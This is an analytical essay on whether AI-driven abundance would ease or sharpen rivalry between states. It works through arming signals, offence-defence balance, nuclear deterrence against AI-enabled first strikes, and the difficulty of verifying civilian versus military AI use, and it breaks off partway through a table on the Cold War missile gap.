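Arming is a stronger signal of greed when fewer security seekers also arm. Suppose one state in ten is greedy and always arms. If only one security seeker in twenty arms, a state that arms has a 69% chance of being greedy. If half of them arm, the chance is 18%. If abundance depended on restraint, most security seekers would stop arming, so arming would reveal a lot about a state's motives. If abundance arrives regardless, security seekers have at least as much reason to arm as before, and an observer learns very little from seeing a state do so.

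Even offensive weapons are weak evidence that a state wants more than security. A state that seeks only security might buy them because attack has the advantage. Glaser notes that it might also buy them to protect distant allies, to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or to deter an enemy by threatening to counterattack.

The worse danger is that a confident state misreads a frightened one. Glaser describes a democracy that believes everyone can see it is peaceful, and so expands its forces without much thought. Its rival is less sure and arms in response. Convinced that the rival knew it was safe, the democracy concludes that the rival is greedy. A government that had offered to share the wealth from AI could easily make the same mistake, by assuming that its offer left others no reason to doubt its intentions.

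### Can anyone know what a rival wants?

Offensive realists doubt that any of this gives a state enough confidence to lower its guard. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues that uncertainty about intentions is unavoidable and pushes great powers to compete. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In a later book, he contends that even in Gorbachev's time, as the Cold War ended, the superpowers still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

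Glaser replies that a state that lacks information has no reason to become more pessimistic, and that assuming the worst leads to overly provocative policies. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational state can't ignore a signal that security seekers send more often than greedy states do. Based on their own experiment, they think the theory may still describe how some people behave.

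The offensive realists are more convincing when they point out that intentions change. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and Glaser accepts that nobody can eliminate uncertainty about whether a rival will become greedier. A pledge of restraint by a state leading in AI would not remove that uncertainty.

Suppose a state knows that its rival is a security seeker today, but there is a 2% chance each year that the rival turns greedy. After five years, the state can be only about 90% sure that the rival is still a security seeker, which is below the 92% it needs in the original example. If abundance depends on restraint and the threshold is 50%, its confidence stays above the threshold for about 34 years.

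A state needs this confidence only for as long as it would take to notice a change and rearm. If that takes a year, the 2% risk is easily tolerable in every row of the table. But a rival's good intentions today are much less reassuring if it could gain a decisive lead within months and keep it.

How much a state loses by misplacing its trust also matters. In the original example, raising the payoff for being caught unarmed from −20 to −2 cuts the trust that a state needs from 92% to 67%, without making anyone richer or less greedy. A state that could hold off an attack until it had rearmed would face roughly that smaller loss, so the trust it needs depends a good deal on whether advanced AI makes defending easier or harder.

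## Would advanced AI favour attackers or defenders?

The balance between attack and defence determines how big a lead a state needs before it can conquer a rival. The political scientist Van Evera suggests measuring this balance by the resource advantage an attacker needs for a given chance of success. Because attacking is almost never easier than defending, he calls a period "offence dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual.

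Suppose again that two equal states grow at 30% and 3% a year, and that their forces grow in line with their output. If a successful attack takes three times the defender's forces, the slower state has nearly five years before its rival can conquer it. If 1.2 times is enough, it has about nine months. Even a modest lead is therefore frightening when attack is easy. As Jervis argued, easy attack also makes striking first advantageous in a crisis.

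States may be worse off when attack has an intermediate advantage than when it is very easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches this result in a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. At an intermediate advantage, both states pay for heavy armaments, and any war is a large one. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but quicker and cheaper. The lower cost matters little, however, to a state that expects its defeat to be permanent.

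### Claims of a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers think advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. The usual argument starts with AI that can do AI research. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a small lead could grow very quickly once one group automates that research, because each improved system would speed up work on the next. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, perhaps with new "wonder weapons".

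According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the advantage would also have to come as a sudden jump, because a technology that spreads gradually through economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, may not favour the state that developed it. The paper adds that the leader must be able to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, assumes that the leader can do this, leaving the loser with no second strike.

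The same paper's formula for nuclear attack shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a first strike takes resources worth I to mount, disarms the enemy with probability π, and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage worth D. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth (I + (1−π)D)/π. With illustrative values of 1 for I and 100 for D, a state with a 50% chance of disarming its enemy would need a prize worth 102 to break even, while a state with a 95% chance would need one worth about 6.3.

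Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, so a sudden advance in detection could raise π a great deal. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. When the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines then started its first patrol, undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what its planners expected by the end of its service life.

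### Fearon's argument from nuclear deterrence

James Fearon gives a detailed rebuttal in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

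If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons break the link between output and survival that the contest formulas assume. A nuclear-armed state would be no easier to conquer after its rival became ten times richer. To conquer it, the rival would need either a first strike that eliminated its nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against them.

For a first strike to work, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Fearon thinks this would take thousands of uncertain steps. If there were only 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work on just 37% of attempts. For a 99% chance overall, each step would have to work 99.999% of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a very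 capable AI could estimate the chance of success.

The defender can also make the problem harder, for example with decoys. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that combining data from many sensors to locate every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in time. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems might spare the attacker this search, but its effects would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

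Even if AI made a perfect missile shield possible, an enemy could still deliver nuclear weapons by smuggling small bombs into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Fearon notes that Russia, apparently in part because of American missile defences, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it might be able to leave on the seabed. He concedes that AI capable of reliable mind control would defeat all these measures, but in that case people might have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

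In Fearon's account, war remains possible even with nuclear weapons. He compares wars between states without them to wrestling matches, where strength decides, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. A poorer state can win such an auction if it cares more about what is at stake. But a state with better AI might still seize marginal territory, and the argument does not apply to most states, because they have no nuclear weapons.

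### Could a large lead undo nuclear deterrence?

Many of Fearon's countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress in weapons has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces, but that AI could make it too fast.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming first strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

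In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building a shield puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, and the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. A tenfold cut would only make the two cost the same.

Judging by Pimpale's own cost figures, even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. He expects further savings on components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

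A leading state might not need such savings if it were much richer. With ten times its rival's output, it could spend $10 million to stop each $1 million missile without using a larger share of its economy than the rival does. So a rival's faster growth could threaten a nuclear-armed state after all. But Pimpale's list of what an attacker must overcome omits smuggled bombs and torpedoes placed on the seabed, which Fearon suggests as ways around a missile shield of any size.

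Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are also sceptical. In an interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), they argue that seeking dominance would still be a huge gamble even with a first strike that was 95% effective. If "95% effective" means destroying 95% of the enemy's warheads, a strike on 400 would leave 20. That is much worse for the attacker than the 95% chance of complete success in the formula above. But according to their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, they accept that very fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states had time to adapt.

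Fearon makes a similar concession. If AI weakened today's second-strike forces, states would race to restore them, and he expects this race to be dangerous as well as costly. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

States might also respond by giving machines more control. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear powers with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways, which could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Pimpale expects worried states to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any enemy weapon has landed. They could make this change well before a rival was able to disarm them.

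### What happens when both sides invest more?

Abundance might let both attackers and defenders spend far more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides spend more, this often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. The attacker can exploit only those the defender has missed. If each side finds three, the attacker will have 3 × 7/10 = 2.1 usable flaws on average. If each side finds all ten, the attacker will have none.

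Their other model concerns an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack. In this version, each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has three units, the defender has 0.3 at every point. The attacker puts a full unit at each of three points, loses 0.6 breaking through at each, and gets the remaining 0.4 past the line, for a total of 1.2. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit that the attacker can fit there.

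| Units invested by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker does well at first because it can exploit gaps in the defence, but does badly once the defender has filled them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by attacking through Belgium. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line. They think the defence might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

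The outlook for defenders is much better in these models than in the earlier example of an ocean that stops small fleets but not large ones. Once the defender has filled every gap, even a far richer attacker gains nothing, so a slow-growing state could be safe without matching its rival's spending. But the invasion model covers only one assault, and a richer attacker could presumably send more forces after the first assault failed.

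Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern, because interceptors would interfere with each other long before there were enough to stop every missile. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two of ten missiles get through, or 200 of a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose example is an attack on a warship, say this kind of growth favours the attacker. Between nuclear powers, though, the prospect of retaliatory missiles getting through deters war. If both powers expanded their missiles and interceptors in proportion, a state that struck first would be even less protected from retaliation.

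### Drones and conventional war

Evidence from recent wars is mixed. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. He guesses that AI would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting would make that deadlier. He also expects long delays between an AI designing a weapon and an army being able to use it.

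Numbers may matter more than quality in drone warfare. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to increase mass and deception. ScienceBlog's account of the report describes a swarm of 950 simple drones beating a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War. In the best-known version of that model, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number, so a side with half as many drones needs each to be four times as good to match the other side. This favours the state with the larger industrial output, whether it is attacking or defending.

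Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger drone swarms to help attackers at first. They think it possible, but far from certain, that defenders will eventually fill the airspace around a target with their own drones, which can hover and coordinate in ways that interceptor missiles can't.

Drones can threaten nuclear forces too. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked strategic bombers at their airfields. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay on the Kritik Bakis website, points out that Russia had long said a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. The operation supports Fearon's claim that a determined enemy can get weapons past a border, but it also shows that bombers parked in the open are poor second-strike forces and that a nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every attack.

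### Cyber and biological attack

AI is likely to make cyberattacks more powerful because it can do work that now requires scarce experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that the shortage of these experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, human testers could still find flaws that automated tools missed. In 2026, Pimpale cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration of AI-driven vulnerability discovery. He doubts that anyone could hack a nuclear early-warning system outright, but thinks such tools could confuse it, delay it or make its owners trust it less.

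In the model of software flaws, both sides are safest once they have searched thoroughly and most exposed when they are about halfway through the search. A gap between their progress makes the middle stage worse. If the attacker has found all ten flaws and the defender only two, the attacker has eight to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But they assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a flaw stops being useful once the defender finds it. In practice, programmers keep writing code and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

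Fearon thinks cyber weapons could mildly discourage war if each side suspects that the other has broken into its systems, because neither can then be sure that a complicated operation will work. If only one side could clear out intruders while disabling its enemy's communications, it would have a large advantage, at least for a while.

Biological weapons are less useful for conquest, since a state that releases a contagious disease may infect its own people, so Fearon is somewhat less worried about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. If AI let anyone design and build a deadly pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. Defenders would have to stop all of them or produce vaccines very fast. This danger gives rival governments a reason to cooperate, though a government might also see a neighbour's poorly guarded AI as a threat.

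### Drexler's case for mass defence

Drexler thinks states could make defence dominant by building far more of it than offence. The table gives the full payoffs from *Coercive Cooperation* discussed earlier, with A's payoff first.

| | B seeks mutual security | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks mutual security** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

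He argues that states end up in the bottom right cell because they don't believe mutual security is technically possible. They also stay there because their military institutions are built around winning and they fear that a rival will exploit any restraint.

With these payoffs, a state does better by seeking domination even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, because it gets 100 instead of 95. If the rival also seeks domination, and the race is an even bet between 100 and −100, the state gets 0 on average by racing instead of −100 by holding back.

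Strong defences could reduce both the gain from seeking domination and the harm to the other side. Suppose they cut the value of a one-sided bid for domination from 100 to 90 and the other side's loss from 100 to 20. Each state should then choose mutual security if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. If defences cut the loss to 5, each state needs to be only 50% sure.

Such defences wouldn't have to be cheaper than attack. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes states build attack and defence on roughly the same scale. Suppose a dollar of attack is worth three dollars of defence. Under the contest formula that allows for stalemate, two states with equal forces would each have a 75% chance of conquering the other. If each had 100 units of defence for every unit of attack, that chance would fall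 to about 3%.

This works only if each side can be sure that the other's 100 units will remain defensive. If one state converted all of its units to offence, its chance of conquest would return to 75%. If it converted only ten before its rival responded, the chance would still be about 25%. Drexler proposes deploying "precisely constrained weapon systems" that outsiders can verify. But he also points out that much of the technology for making offensive weapons could also make defensive ones, so arms makers could switch to defence without scrapping their factories. A rival would worry that they could switch back to making offensive weapons.

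Even defences that can't be converted may look like preparations for attack. A state can use a missile shield to protect its cities or to stop the few enemy missiles that survive its own first strike. For this reason, Pimpale counts interceptors among the tools of a disarming attack. Mass production of missile defences could therefore revive the fears that second-strike forces now restrain, unless both sides gained the same protection at about the same time.

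A state's exposure during the build-up depends on how fast the build-up goes. Suppose two states build identical defences, but one starts three months late. If the work takes five years, the late starter is 95% finished when the other finishes. If AI cuts the work to six months, the late starter is only half finished. Drexler says the transition must be incremental, but he thinks AI might greatly speed up each step, and some of his scenarios take only months. States outside the agreement might have no such defences.

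The order in which AI capabilities arrive makes this harder. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects provably secure software first, then better verification, then enormous productive capacity, and mass defence last. For some time, then, states would be able to produce huge numbers of weapons but not yet the defences against them. He accepts that offence-oriented competition may come first.

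Rivals could reduce the danger by starting with measures of little use in an attack, such as secure software, hardened shelters and better protection for second-strike forces, and leaving missile shields until last. Each would still need a way to tell what the other was using its AI and factories for.

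## Can AI built for prosperity be told apart from AI built for war?

The same chips, data centres and AI models can serve medicine, industry or war. One example is research on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. These could improve power grids and medical scanners. They could also make it practical to spread sensors across the sea that detect submarines by the magnetic trace of their hulls. A laboratory could do years of this research before anyone had to choose between the civilian and military uses.

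The abundance argument depends on AI that can automate research and production in nearly every field, including weapons design. An AI system that only reads X-rays would worry a rival much less, but it wouldn't make everyone a hundred times richer.

Products on sale in 2026 already show the overlap between civilian and military AI. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra for general work and restricts access to its strongest cyber functions. In both cases the limits apply to customers, so a foreign government can learn very little from them about what the developer, or the developer's own government, could do with the same model.

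### The dead zone

Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian technology. They add a second variable, integration, which measures how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Integration matters because an inspector who examines one item of a widely used technology learns about much more than that item.

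| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects for arms control. Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few or no inspections. Warships |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Agreements with intrusive inspections. Nuclear technology | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. States accept this because the inside of a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

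In the dead zone, inspectors need just as much access, but it reveals far more. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

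Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone, and only one of those, biological technology since 1953, produced an agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

Five cases are few, and one of them is motor vehicles, where Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of a treaty as strong support for their theory, although their summary records no attempt to negotiate one. They also leave out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they regard AI as one of these. Their forecast that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" therefore extends the theory beyond the cases that tested it.

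The reasoning behind the forecast is still persuasive. Any sign of an AI system's purpose may lie deep in its code, and states will use AI in so many places that showing the code to a rival could expose much more than that purpose. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the forecasters add that AI could push other technologies into the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like an automated cargo ship. A network of farm drones might become a military swarm within hours.

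### When inspection itself is a threat

States could in principle solve the problem by opening everything to inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they seldom do because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that help their own government win a war. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though, on this account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would reveal its own military weaknesses.

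Their formal model shows how much detection a deal needs. As an illustration, suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 40 more than the state would get if the deal collapsed. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. But the state loses the reward for keeping the deal, worth up to 10, if the other side detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. For that expected loss to reach 3, the other side needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

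If success is worth 80, as it might be with advanced AI, the required chance of detection rises to 67%. Abundance can raise or lower this figure. If the deal itself brings new wealth, so that keeping it is worth 20, the required chance falls to 28%. But if abundance arrives regardless of the deal and multiplies both the reward and the value of success by ten, while a secret programme still costs 1, the required chance rises to 77%.

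Now suppose that the required chance is 67%, and that the inspecting state gets 55 from keeping the deal.

| Access | Chance of catching cheating | Inspecting state's payoff from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 45 | The other state cheats |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 50 | The other state cheats |
| Full inspections | 80% | 60 | The inspecting state attacks |

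No level of access works here, even though both states would prefer a deal that each could trust. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. A useful remedy has to raise the chance of catching cheating without making an attack much more attractive.

### Inspecting one data centre

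Suppose a rival government wants to check a data centre owner's claim that its 100,000 AI chips are used to design medicines and run business software.

| What the inspector sees | What this shows | What it doesn't show | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site from space | Its size and roughly how much power it uses | What work it does | Little that the rival couldn't already find out |
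| The halls and equipment | The number and type of chips and how they connect | Who uses them | The layout of power and cooling, which would help a saboteur |
| Records of chip use | When large jobs ran, and perhaps whether they trained a new model or used a finished one | The purpose of each job | Patterns of activity, such as a surge before a military operation |
| The model | What it can do | What anyone has asked it to do | The model itself, if the inspector can copy it |
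| Every request and result | The apparent purpose of most jobs | Disguised jobs and work at other sites | Trade secrets, medical records and perhaps war plans |

The inspector learns about purpose only in the bottom row of the table, where the owner also has the most to lose. Even there, the inspector can't tell from a request for a better superconductor whether the buyer makes medical scanners or submarine detectors.

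Older weapons programmes were easier for outsiders to observe. Pruet and colleagues note that science has depended on people and massive investment, which gave states some transparency. They list as an open question whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe very little. A state would still have to build and test most weapons, so activity at a factory or test range might reveal them. But by then its rival would have lost the years of warning that a visible research programme used to provide.

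### Counting chips and checking software

One proposed remedy is compute accounting, in which states declare their AI chips and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' working time. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of that time in the imaginary data centre. The missing 1% equals 1,000 chips running all year. If training a leading model takes all 100,000 chips three months, 1,000 chips would need 25 years, so nobody could train one in secret this way. But the missing 1% could still be used to run a finished model. If each chip could run ten copies of an AI researcher, 10,000 copies could work in secret.

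*The Manhattan Trap* makes a more hopeful case for a narrower agreement, one that bans superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks) and leaves other AI alone. An attempt to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Because nobody would yet be using it, inspections would reveal little about the rest of the economy. The paper also argues that checks could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both sides would lose so much in a race. A footnote concedes that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

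This argument works better for a ban than for a world of abundance. An enormous data centre would be suspicious if states had agreed not to build such systems. But if states were counting on these systems to make everyone rich, they would all have enormous data centres, and no one could tell from a centre's size what else it was used for. The systems would also spread through the economy once built, which would remove the other advantage.

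Under another proposal, hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running. An inspector could then confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, without reading anyone's work. This would help if the approved models could do only civilian tasks. With a general-purpose model, the signed statement could be accurate even while somebody used the model to design a missile. Attestation also can't cover chips that the inspector doesn't know about, and a state might fear that the manufacturer had kept a way to read or disable the chips.

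Structured transparency is meant to answer one agreed question while hiding everything else. For example, both states could seal an AI auditor inside the data centre, let it read every job, and allow it to report only how many looked like weapons work. Suppose the centre runs 10 million jobs a year, of which 500 belong to a secret weapons programme. The auditor recognises half of those 500 but wrongly flags one civilian job in a thousand. It would report about 10,250 suspicious jobs, compared with about 10,000 if there were no weapons programme. Someone would have to open the flagged jobs to find out which are military, and that would expose the information the method was meant to hide, as in the bottom row of the table.

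A more accurate auditor seems the most promising of the three remedies because advanced AI could improve it directly. But both governments would have to trust the auditor. Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. If it can, a rival might learn more from even a short report than the owner intended.

### Making military AI recognisable

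Vaynman and Volpe accept that states can't easily control AI itself and propose making its military uses easier to recognise. In their 2025 chapter they call for an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware and separate networks, and design them to produce explanations of their decisions that auditors could check. States outside the group would have to follow its standards to buy advanced military AI from members.

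Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI and could require their suppliers to comply.

The best precedent for the cartel comes from rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, which made the first agreements on long-range missiles easier to reach.

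But the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the clearer distinction was a by-product. A watermark gives its owner no such protection. It also identifies only the systems that carry it, so a state that wanted to cheat could leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early standards make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. Iran had to hide buildings and machinery, though, and a second copy of a model without the watermark would take almost no effort to make.

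In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe set out conditions for the cartel to work. The first state to build advanced AI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, states must not gain a large or lasting advantage by disguising military systems, and the rules must not expose company secrets whose disclosure would weaken members' wider strategic positions. The cartel would probably fail if AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which is the case states fear most. It could still help keep AI-guided ships and cruise missiles distinct from civilian vehicles.

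Their earlier article suggests that states could also escape the dead zone by limiting what they do instead of what they own. For instance, a ban on attacking satellites doesn't require inspecting spacecraft. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that others can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable if one satellite is lost, but not if the attack leaves the victim unable to respond.

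### Would specialised AI be easier to read?

All these remedies work poorly on general models, so it matters whether advanced AI has to be general. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be a single agent with broad goals. He described a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating text or designing a circuit. People could combine these services to do almost anything a general agent could.

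An inspector would find a single-purpose AI system easier to understand. A service that only plans hospital rotas has an obvious purpose, and hardware attestation would be far more informative if it could show that a chip was running only the rota planner. States could also keep military services on separate networks, much as the cartel proposal recommends.

It is hard to verify that Drexler's collection is civilian because it includes services that develop new services. If developing one for designing weapons took two years, an annual inspection would have a good chance of finding the work under way. If it took a week, a state could build the service, use it and delete it between inspections. The state might not need a new service at all, because tools with ordinary civilian uses, such as designing sensors, engines and flight software, could be combined to design a missile. Factories that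 made civilian goods could then build it.

Specialised services would therefore reveal more about what a state is doing today than about what it could do next month. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time between a government's decision to redirect computing to national purposes and when that computing is ready. Suppose a state uses 5% of its AI computing for military work. Redirecting the rest would increase its military computing twentyfold. A rival could wait and watch for signs of this if it expected the change to take two years, but would have good reason to treat all of the computing as military if it expected the change to take a weekend.

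States might be able to lengthen that delay. Chips in civilian data centres could, for example, block new kinds of software until both sides had received several months' notice. Such a lock would give a rival time to respond, provided the owner couldn't remove it or replace the chips in less time than the notice period. It wouldn't show the rival what the chips were doing.

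## Why do defence planners assume the worst about a rival's AI?

When a government can't tell what a rival's AI is for, its defence planners still have to decide what to prepare against. They usually give more weight to what the rival could do than to what they think it intends. This habit is much older than AI and is well documented from the Cold War, because the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet forces and historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built.

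Defence planners assume the worst partly because a rival's intentions can change faster than its forces. A new leader can reverse a policy in a day, but even the high American estimate of 1961 assumed that the Soviet Union would need about 18 months to bring a missile site into service. A state that waits for clear signs of hostility may not have time to arm.

The other reason is that underestimating a rival looks much worse than overestimating it. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes that estimators leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring defeat. They believed that an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

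### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a state can choose a modest defence that costs 1 or a heavy one that costs 4. Either is enough if the rival's AI turns out to be ordinary. If the AI gives the rival a decisive advantage, the state loses a further 100 with the modest defence but only 10 with the heavy one.

If planners put the chance of this at 5%, the average loss is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 with the modest defence and 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.5 with the heavy one. The state should therefore choose the heavy defence, although there is a 95% chance that it will have wasted the extra 3.

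| Chance that the rival's AI is decisive | Average loss, modest defence | Average loss, heavy defence | Lowest average loss | Least bad worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 4.5 | Heavy | Heavy |
| 1% | 2 | 4.1 | Modest | Heavy |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 4.001 | Modest | Heavy |

A planner who wants the lowest average loss switches to the modest defence once the chance falls below about 3.3%. A planner who wants to limit the worst outcome ignores the probability and compares only the worst losses, which are 101 with the modest defence and 14 with the heavy one. That planner would still choose the heavy defence if it cost 90.

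Abundance can push even the first planner towards the heavy defence. If there is ten times as much to lose, so that defeat means a loss of 1,000 or 100, and defences cost the same as before, the threshold falls from 3.3% to 0.33%. If defences also cost ten times as much, the threshold stays at 3.3%.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, according to Garthoff, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

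Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of missiles had begun, and by June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter 1975), compares the US intelligence agencies' main forecast, approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

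| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
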